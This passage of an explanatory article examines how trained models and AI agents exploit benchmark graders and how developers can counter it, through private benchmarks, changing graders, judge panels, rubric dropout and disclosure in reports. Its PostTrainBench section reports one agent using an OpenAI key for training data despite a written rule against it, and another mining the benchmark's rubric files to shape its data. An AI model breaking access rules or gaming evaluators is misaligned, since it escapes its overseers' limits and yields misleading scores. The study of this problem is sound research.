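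The evaluator can restore it by continually finding and filling gaps in its collection. In a simulation based on 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the evaluator knew about only four of eight skills. The loss grew every round without corrections, but rose and then fell with them. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default.

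The theory assumes that a higher score on a task is a real improvement at that task, so it leaves out grader errors. One can extend it to include them by treating each combination of prompts and grader as a separate task. A developer who doesn't know which grader a benchmark will use should then train for the average across the plausible graders. This reduces the effect of errors unique to one grader, but not of errors the graders share. Developers can also probably guess the few models that a benchmark is likely to use as graders.

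### The price of secrecy

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a second paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, divides a benchmark into content and design. Content includes the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. Design is what the benchmark claims to measure and the evidence that it does. The paper recommends keeping content private and making design public, as the College Board does with the SAT, an American college admission test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

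The paper is inconsistent about whether grading rules should be public. It first treats the decision rule as content to be kept private, but later lists scoring criteria among the things that should be transparent. One workable compromise would be to publish how often the grader agrees with experts but keep the grader's model and prompt secret.

Even that would prevent much useful scrutiny. De Oliveira and colleagues could study PESQ's formula, which is how they found that a loud click fools it, and *MeditronFO* could compare HealthBench's judges because the rubrics were public. With a secret grader, outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. Truong and colleagues give the example of SEAL, a set of private leaderboards run by Scale AI. The tests could resemble the training data the company sells, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

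Publishing the tested systems' answers would restore some of this scrutiny. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests sharing evaluation transcripts so that others can spot cheating. Public logs from SWE-bench let people reassess the leaderboard after learning that agents could find fixes in the version history. A model-graded benchmark could publish answers and total scores but withhold the verdict on each criterion, because others could train a copy of the grader on those verdicts. The answers would still reveal much about the questions, so this works best for questions the benchmark is about to retire.

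### New graders, panels and people

A benchmark maker can also change the grader between rounds, so that a policy loses any gain that was specific to the old grader. Scores from different rounds are then not comparable unless the organisers regrade saved answers. For 50 models, 500 prompts and 11 criteria per prompt, regrading takes 275,000 verdicts, about as many as 95 training updates in the runs by Bablani and colleagues. However, developers can train on the new grader too, as some WMT25 teams did when they used GEMBA-ESA as a reward.

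Using a panel of judges reduces the gain from exploiting any one of them. If training has added an undeserved 0.09 to one judge's score, the average of three judges rises by only 0.03. But developers can also train on the whole panel. In the earlier best-of-16 example, selecting by the average of three graders would raise the real share of the gain only from 50% to 60%. An average can also hide a serious disagreement, such as the one between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna over the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Reports should therefore give each judge's score, which requires no extra grading but makes the headline result less tidy.

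Human evaluation is the best protection against errors that models share, but it is slow and expensive, and human raters also respond to surface style. Companies can also exploit it by choosing which results to publish. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 10 points better than it was. Rescoring the chosen version with new votes would remove that bias.

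### An access rule in PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model's score on a chosen benchmark. Two of the seven benchmarks, an easier subset of HealthBench and the creative-writing part of ArenaHard, used GPT-5-mini as the judge.

Accounts differ on the agents' access to the judge. *PostTrainBench* says that some tasks exposed an OpenAI key, which the evaluation script needed, and that a written rule banned any other use of it. The blogger shash42 later wrote, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, that the benchmark withholds API keys by design. The organisers may have tightened the rule in between, although the abstract of the paper's conference version still mentions agents using keys they found.

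At least one agent broke the written rule. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training a model for the writing task and noted after about two and a half hours that it mustn't use OpenAI's API to generate data. It used it for that anyway at about the seventh hour, after several failed training runs. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's limited context.

shash42 argues that withholding keys makes reinforcement learning against a judge impractical, because a capable judge and the model in training hardly fit on one GPU together. Agents mostly fine-tuned on examples instead. Only Claude-based agents tried GRPO, always on tasks with answer keys. For the HealthBench task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own health questions and answers. Kimi K2.5 read the benchmark's files, extracted its themes and rubric criteria and wrote training data to match, which Rank and colleagues counted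 as contamination. According to shash42, the best recent agents usually train on reasoning text from stronger models. If one of those models is related to the judge, the trained model may benefit from preference leakage without any access to the judge.

The agents could still run the evaluation script during development, so they could use the judge's scores to choose a checkpoint.

| Average over four small models | HealthBench subset | ArenaHard writing |
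|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 19.1 | 7.2 |
| Best agent | 18.8 | 10.2 |
| Companies' own trained versions | 43.3 | 70.2 |

On HealthBench, ten hours of work by the best agent did no better than putting a few examples in the prompt. No agent had free use of the judge, so the experiment can't show whether better access to it would have raised the scores, or how much of any rise would have been real improvement.

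### Choosing what to train on

Developers can train on one grader and report scores from another, as Ye, Yue and colleagues did with Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1. This has little downside if the training grader is good, but it doesn't protect against errors that the two graders share.

A stronger training grader helps more, as in the Scale AI study, but costs more. *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) used gpt-4o-mini as its training judge, at $0.15 per million input tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its held-out judge, at $3. At those prices, the budget covered gpt-4o-mini for every training answer but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks.

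A developer can use those checks to decide when to stop training. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the same answers to new prompts. The medical prompts came from HealthBench Hard and the science prompts from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. In the ordinary medical run with Qwen3-8B, the held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points.

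A developer who stopped at the peak would have kept the best model. But a judge used to choose the checkpoint is no longer fully held out, so the final score should come from a different judge. Stopping early also doesn't help if the damage comes right away. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when its medical models were retrained with an ordinary rubric reward, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

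### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout keeps the judge but varies which criteria count towards the reward:

1. For each prompt, the method randomly drops a share of the criteria, usually 30 to 50%, but always keeps at least three.
2. The policy writes 16 answers, and the judge marks every criterion in one call.
3. The reward for each answer is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets. All 16 answers use the same subset, so their rewards are comparable.
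4. GRPO updates the policy as usual.
5. The method draws a new subset at the next step. Tests always use the full rubric.

This takes one extra line of code and no extra judge calls. It is meant to keep a policy from relying on a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion often doesn't count.

On average, dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favours. It multiplies each answer's expected lead by 1 − f, where f is the share of criteria dropped, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It also adds noise, which is greatest when a lead depends on one criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers have an expected lead of 3 points, but the standard deviation of the lead is 3 points for the first and about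 1.2 for the second. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as an established explanation.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent, with the gap in percentage points. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best held-out score | Later held-out score | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
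| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In both subjects, the ordinary run's best checkpoint scored higher than the average with dropout later in training, so a developer who can find the peak would gain more by stopping training there. Dropout is most useful to someone who can't run a second judge.

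The medical gains may be partly luck. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with 50% dropout had a held-out score of 26.2, against 23.2 without dropout, but a second run with the same settings scored only 23.1. Nearly every other result comes from a single run. In medicine, dropout also widened the gap between the judges for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the larger model's score to 27.7, below the ordinary run. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing because it is much larger.

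Many rubrics state one requirement several times. If three criteria cover nearly the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. The researchers report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout, in both subjects and at all three model sizes. The largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary runs just described, and both block runs scored slightly lower than the better one.

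Dropout also can't distinguish a shortcut from a requirement. If a rubric has one criterion for sending a patient to the emergency department, half the training steps won't reward doing so. The researchers suggest exempting such criteria but haven't tested this.

### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes protocol-level rubrics as a remedy, which make it harder for an answer to compensate for missing something essential. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For an urgent medical question, the stages might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". The judge gives one verdict per group, and an answer earns the group's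 points only if it meets every part of the requirement and doesn't trigger the failure clause.

In the insulin example, one group could contain the criteria for explaining why insulin is needed, giving monitoring instructions and not inventing facts, worth 5 + 7 + 8 = 20 points. The other could contain the criteria for addressing the fear of needles, advising consultation with a clinician and avoiding overly technical language, worth 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. Reply B does not address the fear of needles and contains an invented fact, so it fails both groups and scores 0 instead of 0.36.

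But a mistake by the judge now changes the score more. If the judge misses the invention, Reply B earns 20 of the 32 points, so the error adds 0.63 to its score, compared with 0.36 under the ordinary rubric. Grouping also creates more compound requirements, and judges' most common error in the Scale AI study was to accept a reply that met only part of one.

The method still helped. It recovered 38% of the appropriateness that the 4-billion-parameter model had lost under the ordinary reward, and about half of what the 8-billion-parameter model had lost. The smaller model's coverage was also about 3 points higher than under the ordinary reward. Grouping accounted for most of the improvement, since removing the failure clauses lowered the smaller model's appropriateness by only 2.3 points.

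Points still add up across groups, so the policy can raise its reward by writing more. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. On ResearchQA, where breadth is part of the goal, models trained with the method scored slightly lower than those trained with the ordinary reward, at both model sizes.

Imitation did better on appropriateness than any of these rewards. A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on RubricHub's ready-made answers scored 66.3, above the untrained model, and its overall HealthBench score was also slightly higher than that of the model trained with protocol-level rubrics. Imitation did poorly in the studies by Gunjal and colleagues and by Ye, Yue and colleagues, but RubricHub's answers may have suited the task better. However, imitation lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 5 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one.

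### What a report should disclose

Readers usually can't rerun the training, so they depend on what developers report. A useful report would list every grader that influenced the weights, the training data or the choice of checkpoint. It would show how those graders are related to the benchmark's grader, and which prompts, rubrics or scoring rules the training and the benchmark share. It would also include scores from before and after training, with the training grader and a held-out grader both scoring the same answers.

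*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a good test of this list because its researchers were looking for inflated scores and had strong reason to disclose these facts. The table covers the medical experiments as the main text describes them.

| Fact | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Training graders | Doubao-mini supplied the rewards. The text doesn't name the model that grouped the criteria. |
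| Relation to the benchmark's grader | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another company, gave the main scores. |
| Shared material | Training used RubricHub's prompts and rubrics. The physicians' consensus criteria played no part in it. |
| Held-out results | DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the models before and after training, and GPT-5.6-luna provided a second check. |
| Training grader's scores on the same answers | Not given. Doubao-lite, from the same family, is the closest substitute. |

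The paper does well, but readers can't calculate the evaluator-specific gain for Doubao-mini without the missing scores. Developers could supply them with little extra work, since they already have the training grader running.

Disclosing the graders used in training helps only if readers compare them with the test metrics. Tencent's report on Hunyuan-MT lists both, so anyone who compared them would have known to wait for the human scores.
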